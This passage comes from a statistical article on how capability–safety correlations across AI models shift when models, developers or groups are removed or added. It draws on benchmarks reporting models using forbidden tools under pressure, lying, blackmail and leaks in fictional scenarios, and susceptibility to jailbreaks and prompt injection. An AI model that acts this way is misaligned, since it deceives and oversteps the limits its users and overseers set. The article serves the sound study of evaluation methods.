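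Deleting a pair of models usually changes a strong correlation less. At a correlation of 0.70, the factor $1-r^2$ is about 0.5, and deleting the worst pair would typically lower the correlation by only 0.1 or a little more. If deleting two models lowered it to 0.20, those models would deserve a very close look.

Konrad and Kuschnig turn the same idea into a formal test for regression slopes. Their null hypothesis is that the largest influence in the data is no larger than random sampling would produce. They split the remaining data into blocks, find the largest influence in each, and fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes how maxima vary from sample to sample. In a dataset of law students, deleting 77 observations reversed the sign of a coefficient, but their influence was within normal variation under the test. Deleting another set of only 17 observations did not change the sign,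 yet that set's influence was excessive (p = 0.019). A sign change is therefore a poor criterion for unusual influence.

This version of the test isn't practical with 18 models, because blocks of three or four are too small to fit anything. Konrad and Kuschnig's simulations started at 20 observations, and even with well-behaved data, the maxima didn't match the theory until there were about 50. Direct simulation avoids both problems, though it still assumes the models are independent.

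### Why models from one developer are not separate evidence

That assumption is doubtful, because models from one developer often share training data and safety training, and sometimes base weights, the trained network that the developer turned into the finished model. Suppose a company trains its models to refuse almost everything and sells them in three sizes. Their high safety scores all come from the same decision, so three points on the plot are no better evidence than one of how capability and safety are related in general.

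*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models from 14 organisations on 57 safety datasets. Models from the same organisation had more similar results across the tasks than models from different ones. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may depend more on training data than on other factors, assuming that an organisation's models share data and differ mainly in size. But such models usually share safety training too, and the comparison can't separate the two. It also compares models by which tasks they do well on, and two models with the same weak spots can still have different overall safety scores.

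Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence. In their expanded roster, they adjusted the models' safety ranks for capability and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. Across 33 models from seven developers, the share was about 34% for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 57% for resisting jailbreaks. When they left out any one developer, the first share stayed between 27% and 39% and the second between 41% and 69%.

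How much information this costs depends on the capability scores too. If developer $g$ has $m_g$ models, the variance of a fitted slope grows by a factor of roughly

$$1+\rho_x\rho_e\left(\frac{\sum_g m_g^2}{n}-1\right).$$

Here $\rho_x$ measures how alike one developer's models are in capability, and $\rho_e$ measures how alike their residuals are. Both range from 0 (no more alike than any other models) to 1 (identical). For the 18 models the bracket is 2.44, mainly because six of them are from OpenAI. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_e$ are both 0.5, the factor is 1.6, and the 18 models are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. If both are 1, they are equivalent to about five (own arithmetic). The reduction is small when each developer has models across the whole capability range, because $\rho_x$ is then close to zero.

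Models from one developer can differ substantially in safety. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are the same size and have similar GPQA scores, but their AgentHarm safety scores are 0.78 and 0.39. Averaging Meta's models into a single point would lose that difference. It is better to include every model in the estimate, then recompute it with each group deleted to see how much it depends on that group.

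### Deleting whole families and developers

The researcher should define the groups before looking at the safety scores. The narrowest group is models with the same base weights, the next is a product series such as GPT-4.1, and the widest is all models from one developer. If one company has built its model on another's weights, the deletions are worth running twice, once with the model in each company's group.

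The table shows the correlation between GPQA and AgentHarm safety after deleting each developer.

| Developer deleted | Models deleted | Pearson correlation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.06 |
| Meta | 3 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 3 | −0.19 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0.21 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.26 |
| Google | 1 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.15 |
| Qwen | 1 | 0.16 |

Deleting one organization at a time gives correlations from −0.19 to +0.38, a range about twice as wide as the one from deleting single models. With Spearman correlations, deleting Mistral gives −0.28 and deleting Meta gives +0.37.

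Meta's effect comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B, whose deletion alone gives a correlation of 0.33. Mistral's effect comes from its three models together. Deleting any one of them leaves the correlation at 0.05 or higher, and the three separate changes add up to a fall of 0.22, but deleting all three lowers it by 0.34, from faintly positive to faintly negative. Of the 816 possible groups of three models in this roster, only two would lower the correlation further if deleted. Such an extreme group is unlikely to arise by chance, so Mistral's approach to safety at the time is a plausible explanation.

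OpenAI has the most models, but removing them changes the correlation by only 0.10. The correlation is 0.19 without the three GPT-4.1 models and 0.13 without the two GPT-4o models, so neither series has much influence. A developer's number of models is a poor guide to its influence, which depends on whether those models shift the correlation in the same direction.

The objection about worst-case searches also applies less to developer deletion, because there are only eight deletions and the groups don't depend on the safety scores.

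### Which results survive in the audit

Wang and colleagues ran developer deletions for most of their main results. The table lists several of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on harmful and on harmless records.

| Correlation | All models | Deleting one developer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge balanced accuracy with MMLU | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| R-Judge specificity with MMLU | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.32 |
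| R-Judge specificity with GPQA | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.21 |
| R-Judge specificity with AgentHarm safety | 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| InjecAgent robustness with AgentHarm safety | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

Balanced accuracy correlates strongly with MMLU whichever developer is removed. The correlation between specificity and AgentHarm safety could be anywhere from mildly negative to moderately positive, so Wang and colleagues are right not to treat even its near-zero size as stable.

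Correlations near 1 have less room to move, which makes balanced accuracy look less sensitive to the choice of developers than it is. Fisher's z-transformation corrects for this. On that scale, deleting developers moves both correlations about equally, with a range 0.36 wide for balanced accuracy with MMLU and 0.29 wide for specificity with MMLU (own arithmetic). The balanced accuracy result survives because it starts so far from zero, as Broderick and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio would predict.

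The most stable result in the audit is the gap between two correlations. Across the same 20 models, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Subtracting the first from the second gives −1.00 with unrounded values, and the gap stays between −1.16 and −0.90 whichever developer's models Wang and colleagues delete. A stable gap doesn't make either correlation precise, though. The negative one weakened considerably when they later added models, and they couldn't recheck the gap because they hadn't run the customer-service tasks on the new models.

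The audit also includes a case in which one developer changes the overall result. Wang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on three safety scores and two capability scores. AgentHarm pointed in the opposite direction from the other four scores in 17 of 18 single-model deletions, but deleting all of Meta's models reversed this pattern.

### Resampling by developer

Deleting developers shows how much the result depends on each one, but it doesn't provide a margin of error. The usual way to get one is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole developers, with all their models, instead of single models. If the roster has eight developers, each resample draws eight with replacement, and a developer drawn twice counts twice.

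Because there are so few developers, a computer can go through every possible combination, weighting each by its probability. There are 6,435 combinations for eight developers and 24,310 for nine (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues did this for the capability-adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, and got an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. When they assumed that the two models without an AgentHarm score were both very safe (0.90), the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90. Each of those models could really have scored that high, so the finding that the correlation is positive depends partly on two missing results.

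Eight developers are too few for this method to be reliable. Econometricians usually want a few dozen clusters, because with fewer the intervals tend to be too narrow. On average, a draw contains about five of the eight developers. OpenAI, which has a third of the models, is missing from 34% of the draws and appears at least twice in 26% of them (own arithmetic), so the size and makeup of the sample vary widely. Going through all combinations removes the randomness of the draws, but the result still rests on eight developers.

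For the audit's gap of −1.00, resampling individual models gives an interval from −1.48 to −0.49, while resampling developers gives −1.49 to −0.59. If models from one developer resemble each other, the developer interval should normally be wider, but it is slightly narrower. This could mean that the resemblance doesn't affect this result or that nine developers are too few to measure it. Wang and colleagues call their developer intervals descriptive and don't use them as tests, which seems right.

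A simpler check applies the jackknife formula to the eight developer deletions instead of the 18 single-model deletions. For GPQA and AgentHarm safety, this raises the standard error from 0.28 to 0.41. By this measure, the 18 models carry about as much information as eight independent ones (own arithmetic). The 0.41 estimate is very uncertain, because nearly all of it comes from the Meta and Mistral deletions.

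Both methods also treat developers as independent. Li and colleagues found that models trained for the same two languages, including GLM, DeepSeek, Yi and Qwen, often resembled each other on safety tasks although different companies made them. If those companies used similar data, even counting developers overstates the amount of independent evidence.

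## Re-estimating the correlation in different model populations

To find out whether the correlation is the same among closed models, among this year's models or within a single company, a researcher has to compute it separately in each population and check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. Deleting a developer's models doesn't answer this question, because it shows only how much an estimate depends on those models.

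### Splitting the roster

| Split | What it compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access class | Downloadable with closed models | The strongest models are mostly closed |
| Training stage | Base with chat models | Some safety tests make little sense for base models |
| Generation | Older with newer models | Newer models are usually more capable too |
| Developer | One company's models with each other | Very few models per company |

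The procedure is the same for every split:

1. Reproduce the full-roster estimate before splitting anything. When Desai and colleagues replaced the language model that graded four of their benchmarks, they first checked that their code still returned the original scores exactly.
2. Assign every model to a group without looking at its safety score, and note the borderline cases.
3. Use one capability scale for all groups. A principal component fitted to each group separately can weight the ability benchmarks differently, and "capable" then means something different in each group.
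4. Report each group's correlation together with its number of models.
5. Estimate the difference between the groups, with its own interval.

A small set of models usually reveals little about whether a correlation differs between populations. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, using 15 models. It uses the formula $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ to put the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. Splitting 18 models into groups of eight and ten raises the standard errors to 0.38 and 0.33. The two correlations would then have to differ by about 1.0 for chance to be an unlikely explanation (own arithmetic).

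### How a gap between groups feeds the pooled correlation

The correlation across all models can be larger than the correlation within any group of them. If closed models are on average both more capable and safer than downloadable ones, this difference alone produces a positive correlation in the pooled data, even if capability doesn't predict safety within either group.

The size of this effect follows from the numerator of the correlation. A model's distance from the overall mean is its distance from its group's mean plus the group mean's distance from the overall mean. Within a group, the distances from the group's mean add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish. With $n_g$ models in group $g$, this leaves

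$$\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)=\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-\bar x_g)(y_i-\bar y_g)+\sum_g n_g(\bar x_g-\bar x)(\bar y_g-\bar y).$$

The first part on the right comes from differences within groups and the second from gaps between them. With only two groups, the second part equals

$$\frac{n_1n_2}{n}\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)(\bar y_1-\bar y_2).$$

A gap between the groups' averages affects the pooled correlation most when the groups are of similar size and differ in both capability and safety. If they differ in only one, the gap adds nothing to the covariance but still increases the variance, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If they differ in both, the pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation within every group, which is called Simpson's paradox.

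### Downloadable and closed models in the 18-model table

In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 18 models completed all three main benchmarks. Eight have downloadable weights: three Llama models, three Mistral models, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The other ten, from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, are closed. The table shows how their safety scores correlate with the GPQA accuracy developers reported (own calculations).

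| Safety score | All 18 | Eight downloadable | Ten closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent robustness, Pearson | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| InjecAgent robustness, Spearman | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| AgentHarm safety, Pearson | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In all three rows, the pooled correlation is higher than the correlation in either group. For InjecAgent, the closed models average 54.3% on GPQA and 83% on robustness, while the downloadable models average 42.6% and 57%. These differences between the groups add $\frac{8\times10}{18}\times11.7\times25.6$, or about 1,340 squared percentage points, to the numerator of the Pearson correlation. Differences within the groups add about 850, so 61% of the numerator comes from the differences between the groups. Subtracting each group's averages from its models' scores before correlating lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.41 to 0.21.

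Mistral Large is hard to classify because the audit's table doesn't give its version. Mistral offered the first version only through its own and its partners' services but released the weights of later ones for research. Moving the model to the closed group barely changes the two correlations, which become 0.37 and 0.10.

Downloadable weights probably don't make an agent easier to attack. Four of the eight downloadable models, the three Llamas and Mistral-Nemo, have a robustness between 31% and 35%. The other four average 82%, about the same as the closed models. The gap between downloadable and closed models therefore comes mostly from four models by two developers. Without them, the pooled correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.09. This shows how much the 0.41 depends on those four models, but 0.09 isn't a better estimate, because it comes from removing models for their low safety scores.

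The low correlation among the closed models may be due to their similar safety scores. Seven of the ten have a robustness between 87% and 94%, which leaves little variation for capability to predict. Range restriction in capability can't explain the low correlation, because the closed models' GPQA scores are spread about as widely as those of all 18 models.

The difference between 0.36 and 0.09 is also far too small to show that capability and robustness are related differently in the two access classes. By Fisher's method, the 95% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.85 for the downloadable models and from −0.57 to 0.68 for the closed ones (own arithmetic). The split does show, however, that the pooled 0.41, which is just above the 40% threshold, is weak evidence about the correlation within either class.

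The relevant figure depends on the question. A buyer who can choose any of the 18 models can use the pooled correlation, because the gap between the groups matters to that choice. Someone who wants to know whether more capable closed models are safer needs the correlation among closed models, even though it is less precise.

The chat models in *Safetywashing* can't be split into open and closed groups, because all of them have downloadable weights. *Safetywashing* excluded closed models because their answer probabilities were hard to obtain and some of the test software didn't support these models. It did report scores for GPT-4o on ten of the 12 capability benchmarks, and GPT-4o scored clearly above every open model. Closed models that strong would have had high leverage, so adding only a few could have noticeably changed the published correlations.

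### Base and chat models in Safetywashing

The comparison of base and chat models is unusually well controlled. All 26 chat models have a base counterpart, and only one base model, Yi-9B, has no chat counterpart. The two groups therefore have almost the same mix of developers and sizes, and they differ mainly in the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally "does not change markedly" with base models. The table shows some of the correlations with capability that support this statement and some that don't.

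| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −90.6% | −88.6% |
| TruthfulQA, free text | Giving answers that are true | 74.7% | 32.8% |
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 46.5% | 18.4% |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 16.6% | 57.8% |
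| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Withstanding attacks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | 30.8% | −37.3% |

The statement is fair for most of the correlations in the paper's main text, which change by less than 20 points with base models and stay on the same side of the 40% threshold. The exceptions, which all change by more than 30 points, are two bias tests (BBQ Ambiguous and one other), three jailbreak tests and the violations score of MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests for harmful behaviour. Most of the benchmarks that cross the threshold, including TruthfulQA with free text, HaluEval QA and IFEval, appear only in the appendix.

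The TruthfulQA result probably owes a lot to how the test treats empty answers. "I have no comment" counts as true because it contains no false statement. A separate score for informativeness has a correlation with capability of −49.1% among base models and 23.1% among chat models. More capable base models therefore tended to say less, which may partly explain why they said fewer false things. When Ren and colleagues combined truth and informativeness in one score, the order reversed, with correlations of 49.6% for base models and 72.9% for chat models.

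Base models have not been trained to refuse, so a jailbreak test measures something different in them. A weak base model might fail to produce harmful instructions because it can't write coherently, while a strong one can do what the prompt asks. That would explain the correlation of −79.2%. Chat models have refusal training, but its quality varies between developers, so capability predicts their test results less well. "More capable models are easier to jailbreak" describes the base models much better than the chat models, which are the ones people use.

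Crossing the threshold is a poor test of whether a correlation has really changed. If we treat the two rosters as independent samples, the drop is about one standard error for HaluEval QA, two for TruthfulQA and two and a half for the jailbreaks (own arithmetic). This calculation ignores the fact that the models are paired, and with dozens of benchmarks we would expect a few gaps of two standard errors by chance.

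The capability scores also changed. Ren and colleagues ran separate principal component analyses for the base and chat models, and the rankings differed. Qwen-1.5-110B is second among the base models but seventh among the chat models. A change in the correlation can therefore come from the capability scores as well as the safety scores. Computing the capability scores for both groups with the same weights would rule out the weights as a reason for the different rankings, leaving only real changes in ability.

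### Within one developer

Splitting the models by developer removes the differences between developers from the correlation. Wang and colleagues' expanded roster had at least four models from each of six developers, and they correlated capability with two safety scores within each developer.

| Developer | Models | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
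| OpenAI | 8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 5 | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Weighted average | | 0.26 | −0.14 |

Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation of −1.00 would come up by chance once in 24 tries. If capability and safety were unrelated for every developer, the standard deviation of the correlation would be 0.58 with four models, 0.50 with five and 0.38 with eight. The correlations for jailbreaks vary about as much as this would predict, and those for blackmail and leaks vary somewhat more (own arithmetic). This is some evidence that developers really differ on the blackmail and leaks test, but no single row is reliable.

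The weighted averages, which are more useful than the rows, are close to the pooled correlations for the expanded roster (−0.16 for blackmail and leaks, 0.34 for jailbreaks). Gaps between developers therefore add little to either correlation, unlike the gap between access classes in the InjecAgent example. Developers differ a lot in how safe their models are, but those with safer models apparently don't consistently have more capable ones.

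*PropensityBench* reports a correlation of about 0.10 between LMArena Elo and safety, based on 12 models with only a few from each developer. It gives AI agents a safe tool that keeps failing and a forbidden tool that works, then keeps increasing the pressure on them to finish the task. OpenAI's four models used the forbidden tool in 10.5% to 46.1% of scenarios, and Google's three did so in 68.0% to 79.0%. The lowest rate was o3's and the highest was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though both were among the strongest models of their time. The paper concludes that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, but the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.10 with 12 models runs from −0.50 to 0.64 (own arithmetic), so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

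*The MASK Benchmark* has more models, so its negative correlation between training compute and honesty (−0.60 on 27 models) is harder to dismiss as noise. All 27 are from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. The sample excludes Grok 2, which had the highest lying rate (63.0%) in the paper's table of ten well-known models.

Some comparisons within a model family go against the overall trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.6% against 33.4%), and GPT-4.5 lied slightly less often than GPT-4o (43.5% against 44.5%), although the newer models probably used more compute. Two pairs are too few to refute a trend across 27 models, but they are a reason to check whether it holds among the strongest ones.

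MASK's scoring is another reason to check. It counts an answer as a lie only if the answer contradicts what the model says when it isn't under pressure. A weak model that answers neutral questions inconsistently has no clear belief to contradict, so its answers can't count as lies. This would make small models look more honest and could account for part of the negative correlation. A researcher could test this by repeating the analysis with only the questions on which every model has a consistent belief.

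### Drawing random subsets

When there is no obvious way to split a roster, or the groups are too small, the researcher can draw many random subsets of the models and compute the correlation in each. This shows what correlations researchers might have found if they had tested fewer of the same models.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the choice of models. Researchers often validate a new benchmark by checking that it ranks models in the same order as an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that two benchmarks can agree closely across a wide range of models and still disagree about the best few. They recommend using at least ten models at different levels of performance. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, another version of their paper, analyses more than 40 benchmarks and provides a Python package, BenchBench,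 to standardise these comparisons.

Ten models are enough to detect very strong agreement, but too few to tell whether a correlation near the 40% threshold is above or below it. With ten models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.31 to 0.82 (own calculation).

The finding about the best few models is also a reason to draw subsets of models that are close in capability, such as the ten most capable. These subsets have a narrower range of capability, so range restriction alone should lower the correlation. If it falls much further than the range-restriction formula predicts, or changes sign, the relationship is probably different among the most capable models.

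The size of the subsets affects how to interpret their spread. If the variance of an estimate from $n$ models is about $\sigma^2/n$, estimates from subsets of $m$ models vary around the full-roster estimate with a variance of about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1m-\frac1n\right).$$

When random subsets of $m$ models are drawn without replacement from a full roster of $n$, their estimates vary around the full-roster estimate with a variance of about $\sigma^2(1/m - 1/n)$, where $\sigma^2/n$ is the sampling variance of the full-roster estimate. The two variances are equal when $m$ is half of $n$, so the spread of estimates from half-size subsets roughly matches the uncertainty of the full-roster estimate. Larger subsets share too many models, which makes the estimate look more stable than it is.

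Wang and colleagues used subsets of the 20 models to check a gap of −1.00 between two correlations. These are capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks and its correlation with success at customer-service tasks. In subsets of 14 models, the gap was always −0.5 or lower, but any two such subsets share at least eight models, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. In subsets of ten, the gap was still always negative, and 97% of the values were −0.5 or lower. This agrees well with the bootstrap interval for the full roster, whose upper end is −0.49.

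### What happened as the audit added models

The roster in the audit grew in stages, and all the correlations that Wang and colleagues followed changed, some of them considerably.

| Correlation | Smaller roster | Larger roster |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity with AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity with MMLU | 0.85 (9) | 0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity with avoiding blackmail and leaks, adjusted for capability | 0.41 (18) | 0.23 (25) |
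| Capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability with resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

Chance is enough to explain the first row, as the random draws of seven models described at the start suggest. For two unrelated scores on seven independent models, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 occurs about one time in seven (own arithmetic). So there was no need to explain the −0.64 by a trade-off between recognising unsafe behaviour in others and behaving safely, although it looked like one before more models were added.

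The second row is more surprising, because the later value of 0.16 is well below the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 with nine models, which runs from 0.43 to 0.97 (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues computed many correlations, and the most extreme one was probably inflated by chance. The first nine models may also have been atypical, since researchers tend to start with the models that are easiest to run rather than a random sample.

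Part of the change in the third row comes from the rule for including models. The 18 models are those with results on every benchmark. Using all 20 original models that had the necessary scores lowers the correlation from 0.41 to 0.37, and adding five new models lowers it further to 0.23. A table like this should therefore use the same inclusion rule for both sets of models.

### Adding models under a rule fixed in advance

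Adding models provides better evidence than splitting the existing roster, because the original result wasn't based on the new models. But a researcher who adds a few at a time and stops when the correlation looks right can bias the estimate toward the result they expected. Researchers should therefore fix the list of candidates, the reasons for excluding a model and the final number of models before they know any of the new scores.

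Wang and colleagues came close to this. They fixed the rules before each of their two stages, but planned the second after seeing the results of the first. They had also decided to stop following the adjusted R-Judge correlation if it fell below 0.30. It was 0.23, so they left R-Judge out of the second stage. With 25 models the standard error is about 0.2, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.30 is mostly noise, and this rule ended the test early.

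For capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks, they report the correlation at each stage.

| Models | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original roster | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | 0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | 0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | 0.07 |
| Everything together | 40 | −0.16 |

The correlation of 0.07 among the new models is the most informative figure, because only those models provide an independent check. The pooled correlation of −0.16 still includes the 21 models that first suggested a negative relationship.

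Before the second stage, Wang and colleagues predicted a pooled correlation between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that would exclude the original −0.44. The estimate was in the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to 0.22, didn't exclude −0.44. The prediction was also easier to make because more than half of the 40 models had already been tested. A prediction about the 13 new models alone would have been a harder test.

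They also checked whether the new mix of developers could explain the change. They drew subsets of 21 models from the expanded roster, keeping the original number of models from each developer. The median correlation was −0.17, with the middle half of the values between −0.27 and −0.08. The mix of developers therefore isn't the explanation, since choosing other models from the same developers is enough to weaken the correlation, even though on average more than half of the models in each subset are from the original roster (own arithmetic). Newer models may behave differently, but the original 21 could also have been an unlucky sample.

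### Testing the change itself

Judging whether the correlation changed between rosters requires an interval for the change itself. A common mistake is to report a change because one estimate's interval includes zero and the other's doesn't. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was 0.08 on the original roster and 0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60) on the expanded one. The change was 0.26, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no change.

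The two estimates share 21 models, so a formula for independent samples doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues used a bootstrap that takes the overlap into account:

1. Draw 21 models with replacement from the original roster and 19 from the new models.
2. Compute the correlation for the 21 original draws alone, then for all 40.
3. Subtract the first from the second.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

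For avoiding blackmail and leaks, this gave a change of 0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.78. The correlation is weaker on the larger roster for these models, but because the interval includes zero, it's not established that this holds in the wider population.

Comparing the original models with the new ones avoids the overlap and gives a larger contrast, −0.45 against 0.07. On Fisher's z scale, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of 2. Detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five would take nearly 60 models in each generation (own arithmetic). This calculation treats models from the same developer as independent, so the number needed is probably higher.

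## Deciding what to do with an influential model and how to report it

New models take months to arrive, so a researcher who finds an influential model usually has to decide what to do with it using the data at hand. It helps to ask four questions in this order:

1. Does the score contain a data or scoring error?
2. Does the score mean the same thing for this model as for the others?
3. Does the model belong to the target population?
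4. If so, should the researcher keep it, report it separately or give it less weight?

The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions pointless. For example, if a model's score comes from answers that the test software cut off, it doesn't matter whether the model represents the frontier.

### Errors in the data or the scoring

Influential models are worth checking for errors first, because errors often produce extreme scores. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models leave out more medical information when a patient asks than when a doctor does. GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty answers, 85 of which had used up the whole output limit. The scoring treated each one as a complete refusal to help, the worst possible result. All the empty answers were to doctors, so GPT-5.2 seemed to withhold more from doctors than from patients, the opposite of the other five models.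 With the empty answers excluded, it withheld more from patients, by a gap of +0.41, close to the other models' average of +0.38.

Adjusting how one model is scored can also affect a correlation. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents that operate phones. In the general ability test, they allowed Claude Opus 4.6's clicks to land further from the target than other models' clicks, because its coordinates were systematically off. They disclose this, and it doesn't affect the safety scores. But Claude is one of the safest models in their sample, so it would help readers to see its ability score under both the standard and the looser limit.

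### When failure counts as safety

Each AgentHarm task takes several tool calls, for example to find a forger and order a fake passport. The harm score is the share of the task's grading criteria that the agent meets, and the safety score is 1 minus the average harm score. An agent that tries but fails at every step gets the same perfect safety score as one that refuses, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of their audit.

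Inability could explain why Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, has the highest safety score (0.89), but so could frequent refusals. Let $R$ be the share of harmful tasks a model refuses and $H$ its average harm score on the rest. If refused tasks score zero,

$$\text{safety}=R+(1-R)(1-H).$$

The first term comes from refusals and the second from failed attempts. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) provides the figures needed to separate them, including scores on harmless versions of the same tasks.

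| Model | Harm score | Refusals | Harm score when not refusing | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 93.9% | 40.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 33.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 83.0% | 77.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals contribute 0.94 to the safety score and failed attempts only 0.04 (own arithmetic). A jailbreak cut refusals to 33.3% and raised the harm score to 27.5%, which confirms that the model could do part of the work. The suspicion that it scores as safe because it is incapable is therefore mostly wrong in this setup.

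Even if the model had refused nothing, its inability to complete tasks would have helped its safety score, which would have been about 0.59, compared with 0.17 for Mistral Large 2. The 405B version did no better on the harmless tasks than the 8B version, so the problem may be the tool format rather than general ability. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.1 models often wrote malformed tool calls, and they added a special prompt to help.

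The audit's 0.89 comes from a different setup, so it can't be explained from these figures alone. If Llama-3.1-8B was as competent in the audit as in the original paper, it must have refused about 73% of the tasks. If it refused nothing, its harm score was only 11%, about a quarter of its score on the harmless versions in the original paper (own arithmetic). Knowing the model's refusal rate in the audit would largely settle which explanation is right. Across 19 models in the audit, a separately judged refusal rate correlates with safety at 0.69. Across the 15 models in the original paper, the rank correlation is 0.87 (own arithmetic), which suggests that failure at the tasks contributes more to safety scores in the audit.

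The refusal rate is most informative alongside the score on harmless versions of the tasks, the harm score under a jailbreak and a count of malformed tool calls. A model can say both that it won't do something and that it can't, so *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusal and inability separately. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that a safe outcome isn't evidence of the model's judgement when the environment prevents the harm, for example because an account has insufficient funds.

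*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports these measures separately but also combines them into one number, the harmonic mean of the score on harmless tasks and 1 minus the harm score. This number is reasonable for comparing defences, but using it as the safety measure in a safety–capability correlation would put capability into both variables.

### One weak model in a sample of eight

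Tang and colleagues built their test, PhoneSafety, to distinguish safe choices from failures. It contains 700 moments from real phone sessions when the next action could be harmful, such as when a payment screen appears while the agent is trying to download a song. The agent can take the safe action, take the unsafe action or do nothing relevant. In an experiment on 200 cases, removing the screenshots reduced unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%, because agents that couldn't see the screen mostly did nothing relevant.

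The weakest agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases but took the safe one in only 19.0%. The table shows how general ability correlates with three possible safety scores. Tang and colleagues report the 0.24 figure, and I calculated the others from their results.

| Safety score | All eight | Without AutoGLM 9B | Without the three strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe action | −0.01 | 0.70 | −0.84 |
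| Safe action | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Safe share of relevant actions | 0.24 | 0.71 | −0.67 |

Tang and colleagues conclude from a correlation of 0.24 that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. This conclusion depends heavily on one weak model, AutoGLM, without which the correlation is 0.71. AutoGLM took a relevant action in only 28.5% of cases, and in none of the 102 harder cases where both the safe and the unsafe action were clicks. Its 66.7% on the score designed to remove the effect of failure therefore covers an easier set of decisions than the other models' scores do. That is a good reason to report AutoGLM separately, although the 0.71 from the remaining seven models is also very uncertain.

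### Keep, separate or down-weight

Whether Llama-3.1-8B belongs in the sample depends on the target population. It belongs if the estimate is about models that developers could call through an API in 2024–25, but it may not if the estimate is about models that companies would use as agents and it can't reliably call tools. To exclude it for that reason, the researcher should set a minimum standard for tool use and apply it to every model.

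The sensible default is to keep an influential model in the main estimate if its score is correct and comparable to the others and the model belongs to the right population, even if it is far from the fitted line. A model whose score means something different should be reported separately, alongside estimates with and without it. Down-weighting makes sense when several models provide much the same evidence, as models from one developer often do, but not because a model's score is inconvenient.

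The evidence favours keeping Llama-3.1-8B, since refusals explain most of its score in the one setup where they can be separated from failures. The report should also give the correlation without the model, 0.33, and note that the audit's score mixes refusals with failures.

### The dispute over frontier models

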